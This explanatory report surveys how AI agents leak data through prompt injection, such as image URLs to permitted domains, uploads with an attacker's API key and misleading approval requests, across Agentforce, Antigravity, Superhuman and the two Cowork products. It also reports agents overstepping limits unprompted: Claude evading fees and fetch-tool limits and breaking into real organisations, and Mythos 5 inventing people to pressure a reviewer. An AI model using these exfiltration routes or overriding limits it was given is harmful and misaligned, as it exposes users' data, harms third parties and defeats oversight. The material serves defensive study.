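Data can also leave without any tool call, in which case a decision point that judges tool calls has nothing to evaluate. Chat products usually display an agent's reply as part of a web page, and the reply can include images. The user's browser requests each image from the address given in the reply, without waiting for a click. If the agent has put private data into that address, the site's owner receives the data.

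A content security policy restricts this route. The policy, which a website sends to the browser with a page, lists the domains from which the page may load images, scripts and other material. The browser refuses to load anything from other domains.

A third kind of block holds an outgoing message until the user approves it. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that in August 2025 the company began requiring confirmation for all the standard actions of its Agentforce agents. The invented support agent leaked its list of debtors through one of those actions, adding a comment to a support case. An image in a reply doesn't count as an action, so the agent can presumably still include one without asking.

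### Who reads what a permitted domain receives

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with its customer database. Many companies that use the database have a web form that saves visitors' contact details in Salesforce as sales leads. *ForcedLeak* (2025), a report by the security firm Noma, describes how Noma's researchers put instructions into the form's description field, which accepts 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields accept 40 or 80.

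The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent to answer the new lead's questions. The agent then also looked up other leads' email addresses and ended its reply with an image whose URL contained them.

Salesforce's content security policy listed 22 permitted domains for images. One of them, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser compared the image's address with the list, found a match and sent email addresses to Noma's server. The comparison was correct and nobody had edited the list, but the entry had become dangerous when the domain's registration lapsed.

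Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and began to enforce a list of "Trusted URLs" for its agents on 8 September. The company said this would ensure that "no malicious links are called or generated" through prompt injection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed to the list or risk disruption.

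Someone still has to judge each domain on the new list. The old policy permitted every address under amazonaws.com, where any customer of Amazon's cloud can host files and log requests for them. An attacker might therefore not have needed the expired domain, though Noma did not report testing that route.

Google's default list for Antigravity had a similar problem from the start. It included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive there. Developers use the site for testing, which may be why Google included it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a test in which a user asked the agent to follow an online guide to connecting accounting software. Instructions in tiny type in the guide led the agent to gather code and cloud credentials and add them to a webhook.site address. A second agent, which controls the browser, then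 opened that address. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide* says the site was still on the default list in March 2026.

Data can leak through a reputable domain too. The email program Superhuman has an AI assistant, and its content security policy allowed images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, where opening an address that contains an answer can submit it to a form. In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included an unopened email with hidden instructions. The assistant followed them and wrote the contents of other emails into a form address, which it presented as an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it submitted the contents to the researchers' form. A single reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

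Superhuman received the report on a Friday evening in December 2025, disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first fix on Tuesday. PromptArmor ranked this among the best responses it had seen to an AI vulnerability.

Other makers have trusted the same domain. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leaked emails to a Google form through an image in April 2026. OpenAI has since fixed this. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains how administrators can allow web addresses that the product redacts by default, and it uses docs.google.com as its example. The attack may not work there, depending on how the product handles trusted addresses. But an administrator who copies the example would be trusting forms made by strangers as well as the company's own documents.

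### The maker's own server and someone else's key

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, leaked files to Anthropic's own API, the service that programs use to access Claude. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach very few sites, but the API was one of them. The API also stores files, and it puts each upload into the account whose access key comes with the request.

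In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gave Cowork a Word document from the internet that was supposed to help it analyse property files. The document contained hidden instructions and a key to the researchers' own Anthropic account. Without asking for approval, Cowork used that key to upload a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. The upload went to Anthropic's server, but because it used the researchers' key, the file was stored in their account, where they could open it.

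Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found this route in Claude's chat app three months earlier. In *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he notes that the API accepts files of up to 30 megabytes. A file that size carries more than a million times as much data as the 30 or so link choices in Paul's attack on the fetch tool.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later it said the closure had been a mistake and such reports were in scope. The route was still open when Cowork launched in January 2026, and PromptArmor published its demonstration two days later. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

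Better models gave only partial protection. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a separate attack using a malicious guide uploaded by a developer also worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Rehberger found that Claude often refused his instructions because an access key in the text looked suspicious, until he disguised the instructions better.

Rehberger proposed that the virtual machine should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This rule would check the recipient as well as the domain. It is harder to enforce than a domain check because web traffic is normally encrypted, and a filter that sees only the host name can't read the key that identifies the account. The operator would have to decrypt the request at the enforcement point, or have trusted software outside the virtual machine attach the user's own key to every request and discard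 any other key.

That works for a service the maker controls. For other sites, the enforcement point would need rules for how each one identifies a recipient, such as by a form's code number. An easier improvement is to permit only part of a site. Content security policies can specify a path as well as a domain, so Superhuman could in principle have allowed Google's documents but not its forms.

### Messages to the user's own inbox

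Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works in a company's email, chat and files with the permissions of the person using it. Microsoft says in its documentation that Cowork asks for permission before "sensitive actions, like sending an email or posting a message in Teams". According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Cowork doesn't ask when the recipient is the user, and users can't change this.

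The exemption can expose files to outsiders, even though the user is already allowed to read everything the agent can. A message can include images from outside sites, and Microsoft's Teams and Outlook request those images when the user opens the message. Copilot Cowork can also obtain download links that work for anyone who has them. In PromptArmor's test, the agent put such links into the addresses of outside images and sent the user a Teams message containing those images. When the user opened the message, Teams sent the links to the attacker's site, and the attacker could download the files.

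The user's own chat program sent the data out, possibly hours after the agent had finished. A per-call check would have found only two ordinary actions, looking up the user's files and writing to the user. A scan of the message for financial figures would probably also have missed the leak, because the message contained links to the files but none of their contents.

The attack worked in all five trials. Its instructions took up 5 lines of an 81-line skill file, a set of directions that users can download to teach the agent a task. PromptArmor also ran the attack with Claude Opus 4.7 selected, instead of the automatic choice between that model and a smaller one. Opus 4.7 leaked more documents because it searched more thoroughly for the user's recent work.

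An approval request would have given the user a chance to stop the message only if it showed the message's content. Copilot Cowork's activity display did not show the content, even when the user clicked the message's entry. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) demonstrates a similar weakness in Antigravity. The agent was about to read an access key and put it into the address of an outside image. It asked the user to approve "generating a visual debug token", without mentioning the command or the destination, and the user agreed. Odson and Morris conclude that an approval request has to state the actual command and destination, because a model under an attacker's influence may describe them misleadingly.

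PromptArmor published the Copilot Cowork attack as a warning about the product's design and reported no fix from Microsoft. PromptArmor suggests that administrators block file downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, where companies store shared documents. This stops the agent from getting the links, but staff can then view those files only in a browser. They can't download, print or sync them, or open them in programs such as Word and Excel. Users would lose much less if Microsoft instead removed outside images from messages the agent writes.

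### Restrictions that cover one tool

In the Antigravity case, the agent got the credentials by printing the off-limits file with a shell command, as the first section described. The restriction applied only to the file-reading tools, so any program running under the user's account could still read the file. The shell command would have failed too if the user had kept the file off that computer or the operating system had denied the agent's account access to it.

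Antigravity's browser allowlist had the same limitation. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (2025), Rehberger showed that the agent could send data to an attacker's site without approval through a separate tool for reading web pages. The chat window also loaded outside images. Removing webhook.site from the browser's list would have left both routes open.

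A stricter setting called Secure Mode also had a gap. Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, quoted in CyberScoop, found that one kind of call never reached the boundary that Secure Mode enforces. An attacker could use it to run any program on the user's computer. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February.

Superhuman's image policy likewise did not apply to its assistant's web search, which could open any address. PromptArmor found that an attacker could use the search to send out the contents of emails without using Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a network block that the agent's code could get around by having a file-syncing service outside the blocked area make requests on its behalf. Microsoft confirmed in August 2026 that it had dealt with that flaw.

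Google initially responded to the Antigravity findings mostly by disclosing the risk. The program warns new users that data may leak, and PromptArmor did not report its attack privately because Google already knew of the risk. Google also publicly listed such leaks as known issues, which made them ineligible for bug bounties, and said it was working on fixes. But a warning is little help to users who aren't watching the agent, and Google's recommended settings let the agent decide when a person should review its plans and commands. The product also encourages users to run several agents in the background.

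Willison recommends giving coding agents only keys to test accounts with strict spending limits. This limits the damage from a stolen key, whichever tool the agent uses to read it, but doesn't prevent the leak.

### The five cases compared

| Product | Rule in force | Permitted step that carried the data | Finder | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Content security policy for images | Loading an image from a permitted domain that had expired | Noma | Recovered the domain; enforced a list of trusted addresses for agents |
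| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Browser allowlist; files on the ignore list off limits to file-reading tools | Opening a request-logging site on the default list, after reading the file through the shell | PromptArmor | Warned users; listed the risk as a known issue and said fixes were under way |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Content security policy for images | Loading an "image" from a permitted domain that also hosts forms | PromptArmor | Disabled the features on the next working day, then patched them |
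| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Network block with a few permitted domains | Uploading a file to Anthropic's own service with the attacker's key | Rehberger, in the chat app; PromptArmor, in Cowork | Acknowledged the risk; reportedly began updating the virtual machine |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | User approval for emails and Teams messages | Sending the user an unapproved message that loaded outside images | PromptArmor | No fix reported |

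Recovering an expired domain closes one route for one product. Broader repairs, such as Salesforce's new list, still require an operator to work out who can receive data through each permitted domain, which few operators can do for a site as large as Google's or Amazon's.

### Removing outbound requests

The stricter option is to stop the agent from making live requests at all, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT comes close to this. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI turned off other features entirely where it could not give a firm guarantee. It introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and describes it as unnecessary for most users.

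The user gives up a good deal, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*:

- Search results may be missing or out of date.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies, though it can still generate them.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from the web, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online, don't work.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, though the user can upload them.
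- Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor can't use the network.

On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to connected services, along with features for shopping and personal finance. A user who needs one of these can switch the mode off for a single chat, which brings the risk back for that chat.

These restrictions would have blocked the main route in four of the five cases. Agentforce and Superhuman leaked data through images in replies, Antigravity through a live visit to a website, and Claude Cowork through a network request from a command it ran. The restrictions do not rely on a list of domains that could go out of date.

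Copilot Cowork's route is harder to rule out because it ran through a connected app. Lockdown Mode doesn't turn off every app in company-managed workspaces, where administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them against allowing actions that change or send something if an attacker might see the effect, and accepts such actions with caution if only trusted people can see it. A Teams message that users send to themselves would seem to pass that test, because only the user reads it. To recognize the risk, an administrator would have to know that opening the message can send a request to an outside site.

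Lockdown Mode also does not change network access in Codex, the product that leaked emails to a Google form. Hidden instructions may still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. OpenAI does not promise that the mode will prevent every leak, and lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the remaining risks.

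## Agents that worked around a limit with no attacker involved

A model that ignored every injected instruction might still exceed its limits, because agents also work around limits to finish the job their operator gave them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude doing this on real websites. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories, and in two of them Claude found a way past a restriction. Some websites required a token or a fee before releasing data, and Claude's own fetch tool limited the addresses it would open.

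### Data behind a token or a fee

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee, and that it reused access tokens. A fee pays for the service and discourages people from copying all of it. An access token is a string of characters that shows a website that the holder has permission to use its data. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and most of the details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

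The websites' owners set these limits, and the operator's software may have had no rule about them. If so, a per-call check would have treated the request as an ordinary one to a permitted site. An operator could block particular sites, but "meet whatever conditions each website sets" is very hard to write as a rule in Rego or Cedar, because the software would have to recognise the conditions. In practice the operator relies on the model to recognise that a fee is a condition of access, and in these cases the model went ahead without paying.

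### Short addresses for a fetch tool

Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. These services give a long web address a short alias and forward anyone who opens the alias to the original page.

The public version of the tool restricts where an address can come from, which Anthropic does to reduce the risk of data theft, and limits addresses to 250 characters. An alias is most obviously useful for getting around the length limit. That limit may exist for ordinary engineering reasons, but it also leaves less room for private data.

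A URL shortener removes that protection because its alias is short enough to pass the length check. Creating the alias requires giving the service the full address, so any private data in the address reaches the service, and later the destination site. Claude was presumably only trying to open a page, but an agent under an attacker's control could use the same method to send data out.

The tool's error messages may encourage this. According to Anthropic, the tool returns the error code `url_too_long` when an address is too long. An agent can learn from this code that it needs to shorten the address, but not that some ways of doing so might be unacceptable. Coding agents spend much of their time fixing errors, so one might well treat this as another error to fix.

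### Why Anthropic cut off live access

Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, so the company notified each agency and briefed the White House. As Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of cases or the share of runs in which they occurred, so other operators can't use it to estimate how often their own agents might do the same.

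Anthropic nevertheless cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. The tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. It had found most of them only after the agents had sent their requests, in a review of old transcripts that began in July 2026. The decision disrupts evaluations that deliberately give Claude internet access to grade it on real-world tasks.

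Anthropic is continuing the review by searching a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, its own staff's use of Claude, and the training environments where Claude can reach the internet.

### A communication block made of one sentence

The same review started with much more serious cases. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because Claude attacked the same company in four of the runs.

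Each evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude actually did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, so the statement in the prompt was the only limit on external communication.

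Rules in a prompt only make a bad call less likely, and this prompt had almost none. Its instruction was to attack something, with no limits on where to look. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have stopped the attacks. Without them, containment depended on the network settings, which neither company knew were wrong. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

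In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic found this fourth incident in August, in transcripts its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### Nineteen actions that nobody had ruled out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July, but it had deliberately given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

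| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

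AISI's rate of 8% and Anthropic's 6 runs in 141,006 measure different things. AISI counted any action outside the intended scope, and all its agents had open internet access and a hard task. Anthropic counted break-ins across a broad set of runs in which internet access was only a possibility.

The agents broke no stated limit on their use of the internet. AISI had not told them to keep away from real people, and says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. A human tester would probably not have needed it. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and its general security monitoring detected the activity only after it had begun.

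One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. An operator who applies limits to each run separately would miss this, much as the caps on individual purchasing agents did not limit their combined spending.

### Whether the models thought the targets were real

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the setup, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as part of the simulation and Anthropic believed them. By September, it had withdrawn that explanation and blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm).

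Much of the evidence comes from restarting a model partway through its original run, sometimes after editing what it had seen. The three models in the July incidents behaved quite differently.

| Model | What it concluded about its target | What it did | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued | It attacked much less often after seeing clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
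| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Continued | Clearer signs of a real system made little difference, but unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, then a real system | Stopped once it decided the target was real | It usually continued the attack |

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of biased reasoning. It noted early in its run that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it found gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When Anthropic showed the same tool results to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the run, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The evidence was apparently clear enough, but the model misread it when it had a task to finish.

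A mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, though. Clearer evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might harm someone, but it generally carried on. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the institute's evaluation in simulation and found the same pattern. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

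A model in these experiments that calls its surroundings a simulation is right when the researchers have simulated them, so Anthropic is cautious about applying such results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Their position seems stronger for Mythos 5, because it made the same excuse on the real internet, where it was false.

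### When a limit looks like an obstacle

Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, but it assumed that any system it could reach was part of the exercise and that it was therefore allowed to attack it. The company had the same name as the fictional target, which strengthened this assumption.

The wording of the prompt didn't prohibit this. "You do not have internet access" describes the network without forbidding anything, and it becomes false once an agent finds a working connection. "You should not access the internet" would still apply. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends the second wording to companies that test its models, along with a list of in-scope targets and actions.

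An agent could mistake many limits in ordinary software for quirks. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a simulation by the security company Aikido in which a gym's website let members book no more than a week ahead. The server didn't enforce this limit, and in nine of ten runs Claude got past it by sending requests directly to the server. Software that skips the web page may not encounter such a limit, so the booking is weak evidence of bad intent. But in two runs Claude also exploited a flaw that let it cancel other members' reservations, which a person would know was wrong without a written rule.

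Treating limits as obstacles seems to best explain the URL shorteners and much of what Opus 4.7 did, but it explains Mythos 5's behavior less well. Mythos 5 needed an account on a public website to publish its code. The account required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways of paying for a number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't need one. Each requirement was an obstacle, but the model had already worked out that the whole plan would be wrong on the real internet, so recklessness explains its behavior better.

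The explanations may share a cause. A model trained on tasks that it can complete only by cheating may learn that getting past restrictions is part of the job. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents. Anthropic's later investigation found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

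Impossible tasks also lead to misbehavior after training. In several of the incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it failed to reach its intended target. Errors in AISI's prompts led some agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed, though other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Anthropic now asks testers to check that a task is solvable before they run it. Giving agents an easy way to stop and report that a limit prevents them from finishing would presumably also help. The early version of Opus 4.6 seems to have lacked one.

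### What stating the purpose could change

An operator can also tell the agent what a limit is for. "Don't open addresses longer than 250 characters" doesn't cover link shorteners, but "Don't let private data leave through a web address" covers them, the coffee shop's alphabet of links, and routes the operator never thought of. A list of forbidden methods tends to have gaps, as when Antigravity's file restriction didn't cover the shell.

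The reruns of Opus 4.7 give some support to this idea. It attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so information about what the operator wants can change what a model does. That information was about permission, though, and giving a reason might not work as well.

Explaining a limit also gives the agent grounds to argue against it. If the prompt says that a limit protects real companies, a model that concludes the company is fictional can then decide that the limit doesn't apply. Mythos 5 reasoned similarly about its own objection. Sometimes the agent would be right, because a shortener does little harm when there is no private data to leak. But the operator can't easily tell whether an exception is justified or just convenient. It is probably best to state the prohibition without conditions and to give its purpose only as a reason to apply it more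 widely.

Better wording is unlikely to be enough for a reckless model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is a large improvement but still high enough that software needs to enforce the limit.

Some kinds of enforcement are also open to persuasion. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation convinced the monitor too. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before the tool call runs, reliably caught the behaviour. A model trained with such a monitor might learn to evade it, so Anthropic modified the training version to avoid rewarding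 evasion.

A closed network connection blocks a model's internet access regardless of what the model believes or how well it argues. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default, and to verify the configuration before each evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests either. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

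## Experiments on chains of harmless tool calls

Incidents and demonstrations so far show that harmful chains exist, but not how often agents complete them. Since 2025, researchers have measured this by building chains and running them on agents in test environments. In the best-known experiment, agents completed 91.2% of the chains. A later rerun of the same method on newer models, with much stricter rules about what counted, found rates of 6% to 14%.

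In these experiments, a step counts as "harmless" if it looks innocent to a language model, whether or not a guardrail would permit it. The results are therefore limited as evidence about guardrails.

### How the STAC experiment built its chains

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a chain as two to six tool calls in which every call except the last is harmless by itself. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and later to free up disk space by deleting all compressed files. Each request sounds like housekeeping, but the last one deletes the only remaining copy of the document.

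Language models built and ran the chains in five steps:

1. One model chose a harmful goal and planned the calls leading to it.
2. A second ran each call in the test environment and repaired any that failed, so every finished chain was known to work.
3. A third wrote an innocent-sounding request for each call except the last.
4. A fourth asked the agent under test to make the last call, and could try twice more if the agent didn't comply.
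5. A fifth judged whether the attack had reached its goal.

The agent's conversation began with an invented record in which it had already completed the earlier steps, so it had only the last call left to make. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a record, for example by taking over someone's account. But the experiment measures how often agents finish a chain that seems to be under way, and getting an agent to do that is easier for an attacker than leading it through the whole chain.

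### Results on the first eight models

Li and colleagues tested 483 chains on agents using eight models, in 66 simulated environments that included a bank and an office workspace. On average, 80.0% of the attacks succeeded at the first request and 91.2% within three. The success rate within three requests was between 91% and 95% for seven of the models. It was 77.8% for Magistral-Small, partly because that model sometimes lacked the skill to do what the attacker wanted. The judge rated fewer than 1% of the attackers' requests as harmful, and the agents recognised and refused fewer than 2%.

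These models are now old, as none is newer than June 2025. GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, also served as the judge. Li and colleagues have not yet checked its verdicts against those of people or another company's model.

The chain itself accounts for only part of the 91.2%. On 390 of the cases, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with the earlier steps and 72.8% of the time when the attacker made a single request without them.

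The attack also succeeded less often with real tools. Li and colleagues repeated it on GPT-4.1 with a working file server and web browser. The attacker saw only the tools' descriptions, not the data. On 32 matched tasks, 35.5% of attacks succeeded with prepared chains and 12.5% without them.

Spreading an attack over several messages doesn't always make it more likely to succeed. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, compared single messages with longer conversations. Attacks using forged receipts produced 112 forbidden transfers in 2,183 longer conversations and only 1 in 2,184 single messages. For other techniques, the length of the conversation made little difference, so an average over all techniques would have hidden the effect.

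### Results on newer models

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same method on models released up to late 2025. The attacker could send up to 20 messages and reworded its requests when it got stuck. A second attack tried to persuade the agent to take on the whole harmful task. Jiang and colleagues had already confirmed that GPT-5.1 consistently refused the harmful tasks when they were stated openly.

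| Model | Persuasion to do the whole task | Chain of separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% |

When the attacker split up the task, its success rate rose most against the two models that had best resisted persuasion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from about a quarter to almost three quarters. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this model's safety training works against open persuasion but fails when each step is harmless by itself. Part of the gap may exist because the persuading attacker could send only seven messages, and attacks with more messages generally succeeded more often.

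The most recent results come from *X-AgentRed*, in which Jung, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2026) simulated 30 connected services, such as email, calendars and payments, with 914 tools between them. They looked for cases where an ordinary request leads to harm that the user neither asked for nor authorised. In their opening example, a user asks the agent to email a report to a client whose name is in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, finds the report, exports it and sends it. All five calls are allowed, but a manipulated link between the services causes an internal report to leave the company.

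Jung and colleagues generated 250 scenarios with STAC's method and, for each model, another 250 with their own. Their method first maps which tools produce something another tool needs, then follows those connections to find possible chains.

| Model | Harmful outcomes, STAC's method | Harmful outcomes, Jung and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.6% | 18.0% |
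| GLM-5.2 | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0% | 19.6% |

Some of the fall from 91% to these figures probably reflects progress in the models, but the test also became much harder for the attacker. There was no invented record, so the agent had to make every call itself. Two judges also had to agree that real harm had occurred, that the situation was plausible and that every request from the user had stayed harmless. If Jung and colleagues had required only one of the two judges to agree, the rates for their own method would have been 15 to 30 percentage points higher. They did not run an older model under the new rules, so how much of the fall is due to the models is unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

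The difference between the two columns is easier to interpret, because both used the same services and judges. A better search found almost twice as many harmful chains, so any measured rate depends partly on the quality of the search.

### Warnings and filters

The simplest defence is a warning in the agent's instructions. The best warning that Li and colleagues wrote was an instruction to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. With GPT-4.1, it cut the attacker's success rate at the first request from 87.4% to 58.6%. After three requests, the rate rose to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the warning. ToolShield, which gives the agent safety notes drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments, did somewhat better, at 78.1%. When Jiang and colleagues gave their six models a general safety reminder, 58% to 82% of the chains still succeeded.

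When Li and colleagues showed attackers the exact text of the warning, their success fell by a further 7 to 10 points. This happened because the attackers began arguing with the warning, which gave the agent new reasons for suspicion. The attack had worked better when the last request seemed to follow from the earlier ones.

A second model can also screen the conversation one message at a time. Jiang and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a classifier that reads the user's requests but not the tool calls. It reduced the success rate of chains to between 47% and 67%, which is surprising because the requests are designed to look innocent. It barely affected open persuasion, where the harmful purpose should be easier to spot. The difference may arise because Llama Guard also blocks many harmless messages, and a long chain contains more messages it could block. The published comparison doesn't include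 harmless tasks, so it can't show whether this explanation is right. Li and colleagues likewise counted refusals only during attacks, so how their warnings affect ordinary users is unknown.

### Judges that see the whole run

A judge that reads everything the agent has done so far could in principle recognise a chain. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such judges on STAC chains, with GPT-5.1 as the agent. Each judge had to approve or reject every tool call before it ran.

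Some judges read the full record of the run. Others read short notes that a language model updated after each step, keeping only what mattered for safety. In one example, the agent finds a strategy document, looks up a contact and prepares to email them the document. The notes first record that the document is confidential, then that the contact works for another company. The judge approves the two searches and rejects the email.

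| What the judge reads | Judge model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | n/a | 100% | 100% |
| Full record | Qwen3-4B, a small model | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Full record | GPT-5-mini | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Full record | Qwen3-4B, trained for the job | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Notes | Qwen3-4B or GPT-5-mini, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Notes | Qwen3-4B, trained to judge and take notes | 8.3% | 94.4% |

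Even when shown the whole run, GPT-5-mini as the judge missed more than a third of the attacks and prevented the agent from completing half of its legitimate work. With notes but no training, both models rejected everything, which stopped every attack but left the agent unable to do any legitimate work. The trained system was much better than GPT-5-mini with the whole run, both at stopping attacks and at allowing legitimate work. Its notes also roughly halved the text the judge had to process.

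The 94.4% in the last row is based on just 18 harmless tasks left over after training, one of which the agent failed to complete. The same method also produced the training and test chains, which may have made the test chains easier to recognise. When attackers knew how the system worked and tried to manipulate both the notes and the judge, their success rate rose to 12.5%.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also tested judges of this type on prompt injections in real coding agents. It collected 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex in which planted text affected a later action through several steps. In one, the planted text was a false note that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order and the amount against genuine records, accepted the note as true and paid $3,612.59 again. Because the collection includes only attacks that worked,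 it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

The judge traces each part of a proposed action back to the text that led to it. In tests on recorded runs, it caught 86% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of harmless ones. The best competing method caught fewer than half and wrongly blocked 16% to 33%. Each run contained about three actions that needed a verdict, so if the errors were independent, the judge would still interrupt roughly one harmless run in five.

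### Putting the accumulated risk into the model

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDiR, which uses a modified copy of the agent's own model instead of a separate judge. Before each action, the copy reads the whole run and compresses the signs of danger into eight lists of numbers. The system adds these lists to the agent's input, where they influence its choice of the next action. People can't read the lists as they could read a judge's notes.

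A model often refuses a harmful task when somebody states it openly. To train ReDiR, Dai and colleagues collected such refusals and taught the system to produce the same response when the task arrived in pieces.

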